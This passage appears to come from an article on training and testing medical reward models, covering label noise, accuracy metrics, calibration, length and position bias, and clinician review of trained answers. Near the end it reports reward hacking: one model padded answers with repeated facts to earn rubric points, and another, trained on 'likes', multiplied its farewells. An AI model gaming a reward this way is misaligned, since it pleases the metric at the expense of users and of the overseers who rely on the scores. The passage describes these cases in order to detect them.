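The difference is 8.7 percentage points before rounding. The team also found a clear gap in all nine combinations of training settings they tried, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

#### What the 8.7 points measure

Ye and colleagues describe the test labels as physician-aligned, but nearly all of them came from the same Gemini procedure as the corrected training labels. If Gemini consistently handles a certain score in a questionable way, the second model learns to do the same and is marked correct for it on the test. The physicians checked too few cases to measure how much this contributed to the model's test results.

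Unanswerable questions may account for much of the gain too. For 66 of the 887 test questions (7.4%), the correct response was that no score could be calculated. The model trained on the original labels received no reward for this response, so training did little to encourage it. If that model missed all 66 and the other got them all right, the difference would account for 7.4 points of the 8.7-point gain. The true contribution is probably smaller. Recognizing such questions is valuable in medicine, but it is a different improvement from calculating scores more accurately.

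The experiment still shows that label errors can affect a model even after training on thousands of examples. If the training labels were wrong about as often as the test labels, errors in roughly a third of them lowered performance by less than 9 points, and much of their effect therefore averaged out. Repeated errors are the most likely to persist, because a faulty program gives the same wrong result for every similar patient and a model can learn that pattern.

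In this experiment, a program compared one number with one label, without a reward model. A wrong label misled the training only on that question, except where other questions shared the error. For open-ended answers, preference labels first train a reward model, which then scores answers to questions that no clinician has seen. The reward model can average out isolated mistakes, but it can also spread a shared bias to every topic. The 8.7 points therefore can't be used to predict the gain from better preference labels.

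A developer could run the equivalent experiment by collecting two sets of labels for the same preference pairs, perhaps one from quick judgements and one from slower judgements made with guidelines at hand. The developer would then train a reward model on each set of labels, train an answering model against each reward model, and have new clinicians compare the two models' answers blind.

### A test procedure

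Most of the test pairs should use questions sampled at random from what users ask. The developer should add extra pairs on dangerous topics and report those results separately. No question should appear in both the training and test data, even with different answers. The test set should keep ties and disputed pairs, which the consensus test with the family doctors left out.

**The developer should report decisive and three-way accuracy separately.** Decisive accuracy is the share of pairs with a winner in which the better answer scored higher. Three-way accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the scores give the correct result, including ties, where a score gap below a chosen threshold counts as a tie. The developer should set that threshold on other data.

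Suppose the test has 500 decisive pairs and 500 ties. On the decisive pairs, the model predicts the right winner 350 times, the wrong one 50 times and a tie 100 times. On the tied pairs, it predicts a tie 300 times and a winner 200 times. Three-way accuracy is 65%, but a model that predicted a tie for every pair would score 50%. If the better answer scored slightly higher in 60 of the 100 decisive pairs that the model predicted to be ties, decisive accuracy is 410 out of 500, or 82%, so reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

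The developer can test the model against individual clinicians' votes, including those on disputed pairs, as well as against majority labels. To do this, the developer groups pairs by the model's prediction. Where the model gives answer A a 70% chance of being chosen, about 70% of the votes should be for A. If only 55% are, the model is overconfident. Accuracy on unanimous pairs is also worth reporting, because their labels contain the fewest random mistakes.

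The developer should compare the reward model's accuracy with how often clinicians prefer the longer answer, and how often they prefer the answer from the generally stronger model. A reward model that barely beats these simple rules may have learned little medicine. Two sets of pairs checked by clinicians can test directly for length bias. In the first set, the longer answer contains a known error, and the reward model should score the shorter answer higher. In the second, one answer is a padded copy of the other, and the two scores should be nearly equal.

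The order of the answers can't affect a conventional reward model, which scores each answer separately, but it can affect a language model that reads both together. In Nagar and colleagues' general-medicine cases, GPT-4.1-mini chose the first answer displayed 67% of the time. The developer should run such a model on each pair in both orders, report how often its verdict changes and treat any pair where it changes as undecided.

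**Results should be broken down by question type and error severity.** Each group needs enough pairs for a useful estimate. At 80% accuracy, 50 pairs give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points and 400 pairs about 4. For severity, clinicians can mark the worst error in each answer as harmless, moderate or dangerous, much as Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians score safety separately from preference. The most important result is how often the reward model ranks an answer with a dangerous error above one without a dangerous error. Even one such case is worth reading, because it may reveal a whole class of mistakes.

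**Clinicians should also check the answers that training produces.** Every test described so far uses answers that existed before the reward model did. Training then changes the answering model so that its answers score highly, and those answers may differ from anything in the labelled data. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the reward model's scores for such answers are extrapolations.

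The Quark team saw this happen with its rubrics. Early in reinforcement learning, the model began to earn points by writing long, repetitive answers that mentioned as many expected facts as possible, so the team added a penalty for padding. Xu and colleagues also describe experiments at Meta in which a model trained to earn users' "likes" used farewells such as "Bye!" up to four times as often.

At several stages of training, the developer should therefore take about 200 new questions and have clinicians compare the model's current answers with its answers from before training, without knowing which is which. The clinicians should also mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. At $34 a pair, as in the earlier example, five rounds would cost about $34,000. Clinicians who didn't label the training data are the best choice because they are less likely to share its biases.

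The developer can then plot the average reward next to the share of answers that clinicians accept. If both rise, the reward model is still a useful guide. If the reward keeps rising while acceptance stalls or falls, the developer should stop training, return to the last good version and collect new labels on the answers that the reward model overrated.
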